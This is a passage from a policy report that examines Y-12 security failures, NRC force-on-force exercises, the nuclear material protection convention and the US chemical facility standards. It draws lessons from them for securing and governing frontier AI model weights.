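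- Managers swapped in the best-prepared guards and kept others armed and on standby, which could add six or seven people to the normal shift.
- Guards parked trucks where they would provide cover during the fight.

The DOE Office of Inspector General considered this testimony credible but found no documents to confirm or refute it. Two employees of Wackenhut, the guard contractor since 2000, denied leaking anything. They said their training concentrated on the site's most vulnerable points, which the tests also targeted, so a colleague could mistake ordinary preparation for a leak. That may explain some of the accounts, but not the June 2003 test, where investigators established that the two guards had seen the simulations.

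Wackenhut had a reason to want good results, because part of its fee depended on DOE's evaluation of its performance. The company also helped plan the tests its own guards would take, an arrangement the investigators recommended that DOE reconsider. DOE had run the June test to gather realistic data for the site's security plan, so a false success caused by the leak could have weakened that plan. That would have been worse than wasting the $50,000 to $85,000 that an exercise cost.

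### The break-in of July 2012

Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through three fences at Y-12 and reached the outer wall of the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. Oak Ridge Today (2012) named them as Greg Boertje-Obed, Michael Walli and Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun. They defaced the building and beat on its wall with a hammer, but did not get inside. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

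According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), several alarms went off and the guards noticed immediately, but they failed to find out why. A fixed camera covering the spot had been out of service for about six months. One officer checked the area with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the intruders even though they appeared in the picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers who heard the hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning.

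The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle, talking to a supervisor on a cell phone, and noticed the activists only when they walked up and surrendered. He did not draw a weapon or secure the area, and he let them take things out of their backpacks. The fences had slowed the intruders, but nobody responded during that delay.

*Guard Scapegoated in Y-12 Security Debacle*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), defended this officer, who lost his job. POGO described him as the one guard who had done his job by catching the activists. The Inspector General's account of his conduct is much less favourable, but it supports POGO's wider complaint that the blame did not belong to one person.

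Y-12 had classified its cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", so it could delay repairs. DOE required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours, but NNSA's policy set no deadline. When staff tested a device, they checked only that it sent a signal, not that all its features worked. One feature had been broken for an unknown length of time. Had it worked, it would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the security zone.

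Until its security equipment was repaired, Y-12 relied on "compensatory measures", such as sending an officer to look whenever an alarm went off in an area with a broken camera. These measures kept the site formally within its rules, but a senior NNSA official thought that their overuse, together with frequent false alarms, might have made the guards complacent. In addition, one contractor maintained the cameras and sensors while another employed the guards, who often learned that a device was broken only when they tried to use it.

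A month after the break-in, DOE sent inspectors to Y-12. On 29 August, the day before guards were due to take a written security test, an inspector found a copy in a guard official's patrol vehicle, and the inspectors had to rewrite the test. DOE had emailed the original to the site's main contractor to ask whether the questions suited Y-12, but according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report*, it gave no specific instructions for keeping the test secret. The contractor forwarded it to the guard company, where it reached captains and their subordinates. According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, they treated it as a "training aid" and said they had not noticed the heading "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key". Investigators found no evidence that anyone intended to cheat but doubted the employees' testimony, according to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no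 evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012).

### An overseer that also runs the mission

Before the break-in, NNSA considered Y-12 one of its better-performing sites. Since at least 2010, the local federal office had told NNSA headquarters in quarterly reports that the security systems were working well. The office based these reports on the contractors' assessments of themselves, and NNSA then used the reports to give the contractors high ratings.

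In May 2012, two months before the break-in, DOE's Office of Health, Safety and Security concluded that Y-12's systems were highly likely to detect intruders. The DOE Office of Inspector General did not dispute this, but pointed out that the review had covered only the alarms, which did detect the intruders. Contractors and federal officials also received a daily list of faulty equipment, but none of them worked out how the faults together affected an area's security.

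DOE judged whether Y-12 had enough guards, but it also paid for them and needed the site's output. In December 2011, NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget, and the guard contractor responded by ending nightly patrols inside the site. NNSA had earlier dropped an extra barrier around the uranium building. One official said the building was strong enough without it, while others said the reason was cost.

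Federal officials at the site also told investigators they believed that, under NNSA's system of contractor self-governance, they could not press for repairs as long as the contractor had identified the fault and had a compensatory measure in place. One reported being told to look at whether the contractors accomplished the mission, not at how they did it. An outside regulator would have had no production targets to meet and no guards to pay, so it would have had less reason to accept a long repair list. A government that relies on an AI developer's models while inspecting its security would have a milder form of DOE's conflict of interest.

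But an independent regulator would not have been enough, because it can also rely on what a company reports about itself. Not everyone within DOE was complacent, either. The site's own federal manager had questioned the 2003 result, and the Inspector General, who belonged to the department but did not run Y-12, published critical findings both times. Y-12 mainly lacked regular checks of the whole security system by people who had no stake in the result.

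### Notice, realism and who employs the attackers

Critics have long objected that plants know when a mock attack is coming. The NRC (2013) replied that advance notice is necessary for safety, logistics and coordinating the two guard forces. The safety argument is strong, since guards with live ammunition might mistake a surprise exercise for a real attack. But notice also lets a site make its security look better than it usually is. EHS Today reported that a Government Accountability Office review of the older exercises found that plants used more guards than on a normal day.

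After learning of the standby guards, Wackenhut partly fixed the problem at Oak Ridge by recording where everyone was at a given moment and starting the exercise from those positions. Inspectors can also check some things, such as whether cameras work, without warning and without a mock attack. An unannounced visit to Y-12 in the first half of 2012 could have found the broken camera.

Exercises are also artificial, which can help either side. GAO criticised the older exercises for using rubber guns and attackers untrained in terrorist tactics, which made the test easier for the guards. Since 2004 the NRC has used laser gear and a trained attack team. The industry now complains that some simulations are unfair to the guards, and the NRC's staff partly agree. The staff plan to stop physically testing some tactics they can't simulate well, such as entry through narrow openings in a security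 boundary, and to assess the risk in other ways.

The NRC staff also plan to limit how many of the DBT's features an exercise can combine, using a scoring method that the industry is developing. They expect this to produce realistic scenarios that a private guard force can reasonably handle, but they admit that it could look as if exercises no longer test the full DBT. If the limit ruled out combinations that the DBT allows, exercises would in fact no longer test all of it. A tactic that is hard to simulate may also still be easy for a real attacker to use.

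Before September 2001, plants assembled their own mock attack teams, which often included their own security officers, according to the NRC. A standing team replaced these, but for a time the company that managed it, Wackenhut, also guarded a number of the plants. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* acknowledged that people might see a conflict of interest, but said that the attackers and the plant guards were separate, that no attacker took part at his or her home site, and that the NRC designed, ran and judged the exercises.

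The industry still manages the attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, runs one team, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra run another. NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise the teams, which makes it harder for them to go easy on a plant, though an observer may not notice attackers holding back slightly. The NRC's better defence was that it wrote the scenarios itself, so the industry's attackers could not choose an easy target or a weak plan.

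The NRC is now giving up much of that control. In July 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked it to stop leading exercises. The commissioners granted most of that request the following April, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). During the inspection cycle that runs through 2028, licensees may take a larger part in writing the scenarios. Under the staff's proposal, the NRC would still choose the targets, the attack routes and the elements of the DBT to test, and would have to approve the finished scenarios. After that cycle, the NRC plans to switch to observing a single exercise run by the licensee.

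Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that licensees would make exercises more realistic because they know their sites better than the NRC does. The NRC is also dropping labels such as "effective" and "ineffective", which Groom blamed for a win-or-lose mentality that got in the way of learning. Under the staff's proposal, losing an exercise would no longer count as a violation, though inspectors could still act on other deficiencies the exercise revealed. The experience at Oak Ridge lends the change some support, since guards have less reason to cheat on an ungraded test. But the staff warned that licensees might seem less accountable for fixing what went wrong.

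Lyman calls the move to licensee-run exercises "legally dubious" and notes that the staff had not offered the commissioners that option. He recalls that the industry proposed much the same thing before September 2001. Captain David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's tests at the time, dismissed it as "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford".

Under the 2005 law, the NRC "shall conduct security evaluations" that include exercises. The NRC could argue that watching an exercise is a way of evaluating it. The law also requires the agency to reduce conflicts of interest as far as it considers necessary. It now does this with an independent attack team, standard laser equipment and scenarios it writes itself. NRC staff say that none of these protections applies to the licensee-run exercises the agency already observes. The commissioners have asked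 for a transition plan by June 2028 that draws on experience from the current cycle.

Unless that plan supplies new protections, the NRC will depend on licensees to test themselves honestly, much as NNSA depended on its contractors at Y-12. Outsiders will also find it harder to tell whether security is getting worse, because without formal outcomes the NRC can no longer include the number of exercises the guards lost in its annual reports to Congress.

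## The nuclear material convention: duties on states, without inspectors

Terrorists who want a nuclear bomb can look for plutonium or highly enriched uranium wherever the guards are weakest, so one country's poor security endangers the others. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, call access to such material the main bottleneck for a group trying to build a crude device. The international response is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) of 1980, with its 2005 Amendment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, keeps the treaty's records and convenes its conferences. According to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone*, the amended convention is the only legally binding international agreement on guarding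 civilian nuclear material and facilities. It places duties on governments, which then decide what to require of their own companies.

### Rules for shipments

The treaty opened for signature in March 1980 and came into force in February 1987. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, states insisted during the negotiations that guarding material at home was a domestic matter. The 1980 protection standards therefore apply only to international transport, from when a shipment leaves the sender's site until it reaches the receiver's.

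Each party must protect shipments on its territory and on its own ships and aircraft. It may not export nuclear material without assurances that the shipment will have the required protection on the way, and it needs the same assurances to import from a country outside the treaty. A country that refuses to join must therefore meet the same standards to trade with the parties.

How much protection a shipment needs depends on its category. The Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2019), an unofficial consolidated text, gives these thresholds for fresh material, meaning material that has not been in a reactor:

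| Category | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20% | Storage during a shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | As for Category II, plus vetted staff, and guards in close contact with a response force |
| II | Between 500 g and 2 kg | Between 1 kg and 5 kg | A barrier with few, controlled entrances, under constant surveillance |
| III | Between 15 g and 500 g | Between 15 g and 1 kg | An area with controlled access |

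When material in any of the three categories is transported, the sender, receiver and carrier must agree beforehand when and where responsibility passes from one to the next. Category I material also needs escorts who watch it constantly.

The treaty's table treats each material separately, while the American formula adds them up. A plant with 2,100 grams of uranium-235 and 1,200 grams of plutonium is in Category I under the American rules but has two Category II stocks under the treaty. The treaty also requires guards and a barrier without describing an attacker or specifying how strong an assault they must withstand.

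### Prosecute or extradite

The rules on crime and recovery applied to domestic material from the start, including theft from a storage vault. Article 2, in the IAEA's *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, exempts domestic material only from the transport rules. NTI's summary differs, stating that the original convention did not apply to material outside international transport.

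Every party must make it a crime to steal nuclear material, embezzle it, obtain it by fraud or demand it with threats. Unlawful possession or use is also an offence if it is likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. The Amendment added smuggling across a border, sabotage, and organising or helping a group that commits these crimes.

Suppose a citizen of country A steals plutonium in country B and flees to country C. The convention requires B to establish jurisdiction because the theft happened there, and A because the thief is its citizen. C must either extradite the thief or submit the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". If C requires a treaty for extradition and has none with B, it may use the convention as the legal basis. Since the Amendment, C can't refuse extradition merely because the thief had political motives, although it can refuse if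 it has good reason to think that B wants to punish the thief for their religion, ethnic origin or political opinions. The convention does not guarantee a trial, since C's prosecutors might find the evidence too weak.

A state that learns of a theft must inform other concerned states "as soon as possible", and the IAEA where appropriate, but it decides for itself which states are concerned. If a state asks for help, the other parties must cooperate as far as they can in finding the material, and must return what they recover. A state may withhold anything that its own law protects or that would endanger its security, so a government embarrassed by a theft can disclose little.

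### The 2005 Amendment

The push to widen the treaty began before the attacks of 11 September 2001, although NTI links it to them. According to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2006), the official record of the negotiations, discussions started in 1999, and in May 2001 an expert meeting found a clear need for stronger rules. The attacks probably added urgency, but the process was still slow. Austria and 24 other states proposed a text in 2004, and a conference of 88 parties adopted the Amendment by consensus in July 2005. It could take effect only after two-thirds of the parties had ratified it, which took until 2016. The United States ratified it in July 2015.

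The Amendment binds only the states that join it. In July 2025 the IAEA counted 165 parties to the convention, of which 138 had joined the Amendment. The other 27 had accepted the convention's rules on shipments, crime and recovery, but had no treaty duty to guard material that stays within their borders.

The Amendment extends protection to civilian nuclear material in domestic use, storage and transport, and to civilian nuclear facilities. Each state must pass laws on physical protection and give an authority the job of enforcing them. It must also apply twelve "fundamental principles", though only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Together, the principles call for a national version of the four-part plan regime:

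- The state is responsible for the whole system of protection, and must base it on its own current evaluation of the threat.
- The licence holder has the prime responsibility for carrying out protection at its site, and must prepare and practise contingency plans.
- The state should license sites, inspect them and impose effective sanctions, through an authority independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy.
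- Requirements should follow a graded approach that takes account of the threat, how attractive the material is to thieves, and the harm a theft or sabotage could cause.

Other principles cover security culture, layered defences, quality assurance and secrecy. The treaty lets each state decide how strong an attacker to plan for, how often inspectors visit and how large the fines should be. A state can also exempt material that it reasonably judges does not need this protection.

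The Amendment does not apply to material that states keep for military purposes, or to facilities that contain it. The Y-12 weapons plant is therefore exempt, including from the principle of an independent regulator.

### From recommendations to a national threat description

Governments turn to the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection (INFCIRC/225/Revision 5) for more detail. The recommendations advise each state to define a national design-basis threat (DBT). They are not binding, but the Amendment's preamble acknowledges international guidance of this kind.

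In India, the government sets a national DBT. Each facility derives its own DBT from the national one, designs its protection to match, and must get the nuclear regulator's agreement. The national DBT covers outsiders, insiders, and outsiders working with insiders, and assumes they may use force, stealth or deceit.

In November 2008, highly trained gunmen taking directions from Pakistan attacked Mumbai. They did not target a nuclear site, but the attack showed what a small, well-directed team could do in an Indian city. India reviewed its DBT the following year, using the same method that the IAEA later published in Revision 5 in 2011. India revisits the DBT when the threat changes markedly, so the system depends on officials noticing a change. In this case, the evidence was an attack that had already happened.

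The IAEA can update its recommendations far more easily than the parties can amend the treaty. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025), experts met in April and May 2025 to work on the next revision of the recommendations.

### Advice by invitation

The CPPNM does not provide for inspections, as NTI points out. IAEA inspectors do visit nuclear sites, but under separate safeguards agreements. They check that a government is not diverting material to weapons, and don't test whether the guards could stop a thief.

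A state can ask the IAEA for an International Physical Protection Advisory Service mission, in which a team of experts reviews the state's rules and visits some of its sites. The IAEA completed five of these missions between July 2024 and June 2025, including a two-week visit to Rwanda. France received a mission in 2011 and a follow-up, which ended in March 2018, to review what it had done about the earlier recommendations. The IAEA announces missions in press releases but keeps sensitive findings confidential, so outsiders learn that a state has asked for advice without learning much about its weaknesses.

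Advisory missions probably find problems that a government would rather not show to inspectors with power to punish it. But the states with the worst security may be the least likely to request one. The convention requires states to submit only a copy of the laws and regulations that implement it, and even that can take years. NTI notes that Oman, which it lists as accepting the treaty in June 2022, had not submitted its legislation by February 2025.

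A state that thinks another is breaking the treaty can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has opted out of that procedure. China, France, Russia, Israel and Pakistan are among the states that have opted out. Any party may leave the treaty with 180 days' notice.

The parties to the Amendment held their first review conference in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022. They had to examine how states were carrying out the treaty and whether its text was still adequate. Governments exchanged experience and described what they had done to improve protection, but the meeting did not lead to changes to the treaty or add inspections. The next conference is due in April 2027.

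### What the theft figures show

The IAEA also runs a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control. Its 145 participating states reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Almost 55 percent of the thefts, or about 400, happened during authorised transport. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the material has not been recovered in more than 59 percent of those cases, or roughly 240.

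Most of these thieves were not trying to build a bomb. The items lost or stolen were mainly radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which thieves may take for their resale or scrap value. The CPPNM doesn't cover these sources. Only about 14 percent of all incidents involved nuclear material, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The IAEA considered 359 incidents likely to be connected with trafficking or malicious use, and could not determine the motive in about a quarter of all cases. Authorities last seized kilograms of potentially weapons-usable material in 1994.

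That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the convention works. Seizures reveal only the smugglers who were caught, and the IAEA does not know how many sales have succeeded. Reporting is also voluntary. In 2025, 34 states reported 236 incidents, up from 147 the year before, and the IAEA attributed the rise to late reports of older incidents. The other 111 states may have had no incidents, or may have had some and not reported them.

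### What a treaty on model weights could copy

Governments could most easily copy the convention's criminal provisions. They would make it a crime to steal model weights or knowingly use stolen ones, and would agree to prosecute or extradite anyone on their territory who had done so. This would help if an employee copied a model and flew abroad, or if a criminal gang tried to sell one. Many countries already punish hacking and the theft of trade secrets, so the main gain would be the duty to prosecute or extradite.

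But it would probably lead to fewer arrests than the nuclear version. Case Lackner and Kara observe that attackers are likely to need physical access to complete an attack on the highest-risk nuclear facilities, which exposes them to arrest. A hacker can steal weights from home. If a government ordered the theft, the only police able to arrest the hacker answer to that government.

A duty to report theft would also be useful. Other governments couldn't undo the theft by recovering the weights, because the thief might have kept a copy, but they could prepare for what the model can do. If it was good at finding flaws in software, for example, they could warn the operators of important networks. The treaty would need a narrower exemption for sensitive information than the CPPNM has, since a government could easily classify everything about a stolen frontier model.

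Shared minimum levels of protection are harder to write. The CPPNM can set its thresholds in kilograms, but AI has no equally stable measure. The usual substitute is the amount of computing used in training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny and says it is meant to rise over time. If changing the threshold took as long as bringing the 2005 Amendment into force, the number would be useless well before the parties had finished. They would do better to put the principles in the treaty and the numbers in guidance that experts can revise, as the nuclear parties do with INFCIRC/225, although states would then be free to ignore the numbers.

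The CPPNM's rule on responsibility during transport is also worth copying. Nuclear and radioactive material often disappears after leaving its usual site, and the Meta and Mistral models also leaked after leaving theirs. Under the convention's principles, a state remains responsible for a shipment until another state properly takes over. A treaty on model weights could apply the same rule when a company in one country runs its model in another country's data centre.

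### When a party to the treaty is the thief

The CPPNM depends on governments wanting to stop thieves. It does not cover what armed forces do in a war, which other international law governs. This gap was obvious at the 2022 conference, which opened about a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. The American delegate, Bonnie Jenkins, called Russia's actions at Ukrainian nuclear facilities "brazen and irresponsible". Ukraine had co-sponsored the Amendment, and a Russian had been a vice-president of the conference that adopted it.

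With AI weights, the thief may be a hostile government. A treaty could leave out spying by governments and cover only theft by criminals, terrorists and dishonest employees. Rivals can agree to a treaty like that, as India and Pakistan did when they joined the CPPNM. It would still be worth having, since a government that steals weights for itself may not want a terrorist group to have them. But it would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service from copying a developer's weights. Governments could instead promise not to steal each other's weights, but they would find it very hard to check whether anyone kept the promise.

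Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" usually refer to the Agency's safeguards inspections, not the CPPNM. Belfield suggests an International AI Agency that would harmonise national rules, including those on weight security, and monitor whether states followed them, eventually with audits and inspections of data centres. Companies would begin by telling their government how they protect weights, and the requirements would tighten over time, for example by following RAND's five security levels. At the top two levels, companies might need help from their country's intelligence and security agencies. Belfield wrote that no company met the third level at the time, though OpenAI and Anthropic may have reached it since.

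Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" to make states take part. Only countries that comply with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips. This resembles the CPPNM's trade rule but would have far more force, because few companies make the chips and every large AI project needs them. The agreement would put less pressure on a country that makes its own good chips. It would also be a weaker sanction against theft than against unauthorised training, because a thief short of chips could still run a stolen model on a small scale. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the scheme would be much weaker if developers could train frontier models on computers spread across many places, or with much less computing power.

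In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that the likely violators are well-resourced governments. They list protecting weights against theft among the measures that need work before any agreement exists. One reason is that an agreement might limit how countries use a model, and inspectors can check this only if they can monitor every copy. They therefore suggest securing a data centre well enough to keep the weights inside it and monitoring it closely. They also raise the possibility that good security could make a treaty unnecessary for a while. If the United States kept its lead through chip export controls and very strong protection of weights, it could control frontier development through its own laws.

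Inspection by a foreign government creates a security problem, because an inspector who learns how a developer protects its weights also learns something about how to steal them. Hardware that runs only code both governments have approved, and reveals neither government's secrets to the other, may partly solve this problem. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions soon, but warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

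## US chemical plants: site security plans from 2007 to 2023

In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to write security rules for high-risk chemical plants within six months. The resulting Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) ran from 2007 until July 2023, when Congress let the legal authority behind them expire. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, administered the programme in its later years.

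The NRC knows where every power reactor is because nobody may run one without its licence. DHS had no equivalent list of sites with dangerous chemicals, which farm suppliers, plastics makers and drug companies all use, so it first had to find the sites worth protecting. GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) cites a DHS estimate that about 45,000 American sites made, used or stored hazardous chemicals in 2023. The programme classed about 3,200 of them, or 7 percent, as high-risk. Frontier AI developers are easier to find than these chemical sites, and there are far fewer of them.

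### One company's route to an approved plan

While the programme was running, its rules listed more than 300 "chemicals of interest", each with a quantity at which a site had to report it. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, a fact sheet from 2019, gives two thresholds for chlorine, 2,500 pounds for the danger that attackers might release the gas on site and 500 pounds for the danger of theft. A company that supplied chlorine to swimming pools might have kept it in cylinders holding 150 pounds each. It could have kept three cylinders, or 450 pounds, without reporting it. With eight cylinders, or 1,200 pounds, it would have been over the theft threshold but under the release threshold, so its security plan could have concentrated on preventing theft.

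The company had 60 days to fill in a Top-Screen, an online survey of its chemicals. If it didn't, DHS could presume the site was high-risk, order the company to answer, and eventually fine it or close the site, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007). DHS used the answers to decide whether a site was high-risk and, if so, which of four tiers it belonged in, with Tier 1 being the most dangerous. Suppose DHS put the chlorine supplier in Tier 3.

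Next, the company had to complete a security vulnerability assessment within 90 days of a notice from DHS. The company identified what a thief would want, described possible outside attackers and disloyal employees, and judged how well its existing protection would work against them. For example, it might have found that a driver could take a cylinder at night without anyone noticing until the monthly stock count.

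The site security plan was due within 120 days of notice and had to address every weakness identified in the assessment. The chlorine supplier might have promised to lock the cylinders in an alarmed cage, count them at every shift change, and forbid anyone from entering it alone.

DHS officials then read the plan and, if it seemed to meet the standards, sent a Letter of Authorization. Inspectors next visited the site to verify that the plan described it accurately and that existing and planned measures would be good enough, as CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Process* explains. DHS approved the plan only after this visit, and the company then had to carry it out. NRC approval makes nuclear plans binding in the same way.

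After approval, inspectors were supposed to return every two years, normally with 24 hours' notice. The company also had to audit itself every year and file a new Top-Screen every two or three years, depending on its tier, or within 60 days of a major change. If the company broke its promises, DHS had to issue an order before it could impose a penalty. A company that disobeyed the order faced a fine of up to $41,093 a day or an instruction to stop operating. The company could challenge an order before a neutral official, and DHS had to prove its case.

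Two features of this process caused trouble later. The rules set deadlines for companies at each stage but none for DHS to decide on a plan. They also left out whole classes of site. A public waterworks with the same eight cylinders was exempt, as were sewage works, ports under maritime security rules, and sites run by the Departments of Defense and Energy. Some of these sites had to follow other security rules, but a thief looking for chlorine could choose the site with the weakest protection.

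### The 18 standards

Inspectors judged each plan against 18 performance standards. They covered:

- the site, including its perimeter, its most important assets, control over who and what came in, and the ability to deter, detect and delay attackers (standards 1 to 4);
- the chemicals, including shipping and storage, theft and diversion, and sabotage by insiders (5 to 7);
- computers (8), emergency response (9), the upkeep of alarms and other monitoring equipment (10), training (11) and background checks (12);
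- extra protection when the general threat rose or DHS identified a particular danger to the site (13 and 14);
- reporting and investigating incidents, putting named officials in charge of security, and keeping records (15 to 18).

A site had to address all 18 performance standards, but it could address a standard by showing that the standard didn't apply. For example, a site that held no chemicals worth stealing didn't need special protection against theft.

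**Theft and diversion.** "Diversion" means obtaining a chemical by deception, for example by posing as a customer. CISA's *Risk-Based Performance Standards Guidance* (2009) advises sites at risk of theft to concentrate on the rooms where they keep the chemical, since they have less need for the strong vehicle barriers that protect a tank of toxic gas. It suggests locked racks, alarms that go off when someone moves a container, a rule against working alone, and stock records that quickly show when something is missing. At Tier 1 sites, staff might search every vehicle leaving the site.

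The guidance recommends that sellers prevent diversion by confirming a new customer's identity, delivery address and intended use, and by refusing cash. AI developers that give their weights to customers need similar checks. Mistral's 2024 leak came through a customer, so physical security at its own offices would not have stopped it.

The expected result depended on the tier. For theft, the guidance describes Tier 1 measures as "extremely effective" deterrents and Tier 2 measures as "effective". Tier 3 measures "reduce the likelihood" of theft, and Tier 4 measures are "intended to deter" it. These grades are hard to apply because the guidance doesn't specify whom the measures should deter. A padlock might deter a teenager but not a gang with a cutting torch. The NRC avoids this problem by defining the attacker in its design-basis threat. The chemical guidance offers scenarios, such as a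 vehicle bomb, an assault team and a theft, but it states that they are not "Design Basis" threats and that sites don't have to be able to defend themselves against each one.

That was a reasonable choice for thousands of ordinary businesses, few of which could have afforded defenses against an assault team. But it left inspectors without a fixed benchmark, so two of them could disagree in good faith about whether the same cage met the standard.

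**Cyber security.** The cyber standard was mainly about hackers who might sabotage the computers that control pumps and valves. For sites with a theft problem, though, the guidance points out that the ordering and shipping system may matter more. A thief who can change a delivery address doesn't need to break into a warehouse. Much of the detailed advice would also suit an AI developer:

- Give employees only the access their jobs require, and a separate account each.
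- Allow a connection between a critical system and the outside only if there is a documented business need for it.
- At higher-tier sites, divide the management of computer systems, their administration and their security among three people.
- Review the logs of security events daily at higher-tier sites and weekly at the others.

Such guidance also ages quickly. This document, from May 2009, mentions floppy disks and personal digital assistants among the devices that could carry data past a site's defences. CISA was still planning to strengthen the physical and cyber standards when the programme ended 14 years later, according to *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* by Murray (2023), who was then in charge of chemical security at the agency.

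**Staff vetting.** Companies had to check four things about anyone with unescorted access to restricted areas or critical assets: identity, criminal record, the right to work in the United States, and links to terrorism. They could do the first three checks themselves or hire a firm, but only the government could search its terrorist watchlist for the fourth. DHS started these searches in December 2015 for the sites at greatest risk. It extended them to all high-risk sites in July 2019, twelve years after issuing the standard.

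A company could send employees' names to CISA for vetting, or rely on vetting they had already passed under another federal programme, such as the one for port workers. The cheapest option was to look at an employee's federal badge, but a guard might not notice that it was forged or that the government had cancelled it.

GAO reports that by July 2023 the programme was continuously checking about 500,000 people. Over its lifetime it found 13 who were on the watchlist, or roughly one in 38,000. The government spent about $500,000 a year on it, or around a dollar for each person it was checking at the end. It is hard to say whether the 13 matches justify even that cost, because being on the list is not proof of a plot, and DHS has not said what became of these people. A terrorist watchlist would be of limited use to AI developers, because the insider they most need to worry about may be working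 for a foreign intelligence service and is unlikely to be on it. But like the chemical companies, they depend on the government for the information that would identify a dangerous insider.

### The ban on insisting on a particular measure

Congress barred DHS from rejecting a plan because it included or lacked a particular security measure. The 2014 version of the law, in the U.S. Code's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, also requires the department to reject any plan that fails to meet the performance standards.

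An inspector couldn't reject the chlorine supplier's plan for lacking a camera pointed at the cage. The inspector could object that nobody would notice a theft at night, and the company could then choose between a camera, an alarm and a guard. This protected companies from officials who favored a particular measure and let a university laboratory and a large factory meet the same standard in very different ways.

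But it also made plans slow to review, because officials had to judge whether the measures in each plan were, as a whole, good enough for that site at that tier. They needed expertise in guards and fences, chemistry, and computers, and had thousands of sites to review at once.

In 2014 Congress created a faster way for companies in the two lower tiers to get their plans approved. DHS had to publish "prescriptive guidance" listing specific measures that would be sufficient. A company that adopted them could certify its own plan, and DHS would accept it unless it was plainly deficient. The company also skipped the inspection that normally came before approval.

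In 2017 GAO reported that only two of 2,496 eligible sites had used the expedited route. DHS officials suggested several reasons to GAO: most sites had already submitted an ordinary plan before the route opened, some companies may have found the listed measures too strict, and some may have wanted the inspection because they learned from it. The first reason probably explains much of the result, so the low uptake isn't a fair test of whether companies prefer flexible rules. But it does suggest that a regulator should offer a simple route at the start, before sites have done the work for the complicated one.

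### 4,200 plans and no approvals

For several years the programme looked like a success. DHS told Congress about the rules it had issued and its meetings with industry, and people often described CFATS as a model partnership between government and business. According to Security Magazine's *Measuring Industry Progress After CFATS*, Fox News published a confidential memo on 22 December 2011. Penny Anderson, the new director of the office that ran the programme, had written it for her superiors at DHS.

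At a hearing in March 2012, Daniel Lungren, the Republican chairman of the subcommittee that oversaw the programme, said that companies had submitted 4,200 site security plans and that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had not given final approval to any of them (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Chemical Facilities Anti-Terrorism Standards Program*, 2013). In his written statement, he said instead that DHS had approved fewer than 50. That figure may include preliminary approvals.

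The memo described an office that wasn't ready for its main job. The office had hired people without the right skills and, despite spending millions of dollars on training contracts, had no proper training course for inspectors. Some supervisors had got their jobs through personal relationships. By then Congress had given DHS about $442 million for CFATS and a smaller programme on ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be used in bombs. The memo partly blamed Congress for demanding the rules so quickly. Lungren replied that the six-month limit had expressed urgency and was never really a hard deadline.

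Lungren also defended the programme, saying that companies had reported their chemicals, assessed their weaknesses and spent billions of dollars on security, and that the failures came in the last phase, when DHS was supposed to check the results. That is a fair point, since a fence keeps people out even if no official has approved it. But without approvals and inspections, DHS had only the companies' word that the security measures were in place.

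Members of both parties were angry that DHS officials had never mentioned these problems in several years of hearings and briefings. Congress had heard about rules issued and meetings held, but it needed to know how many plans DHS had approved and how many sites it had inspected. Lungren now asked for those figures every quarter.

In April 2013 GAO estimated that DHS would need another seven to nine years to review the roughly 3,120 plans then waiting, a rate of 29 to 37 plans a month. Specialists in different subjects had previously read each plan one after another, which caused bottlenecks, but by then DHS had them working on different parts of a plan at the same time.

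The backlog shrank much faster than GAO had predicted. By July 2015 GAO expected DHS to finish the remaining 900 or so plans within nine to twelve months, and by 2018 the backlog was gone. But approval did not always mean that a site was secure. GAO found in 2015 that 34 of the first 69 sites inspected for compliance had missed deadlines in their plans for putting promised measures in place.

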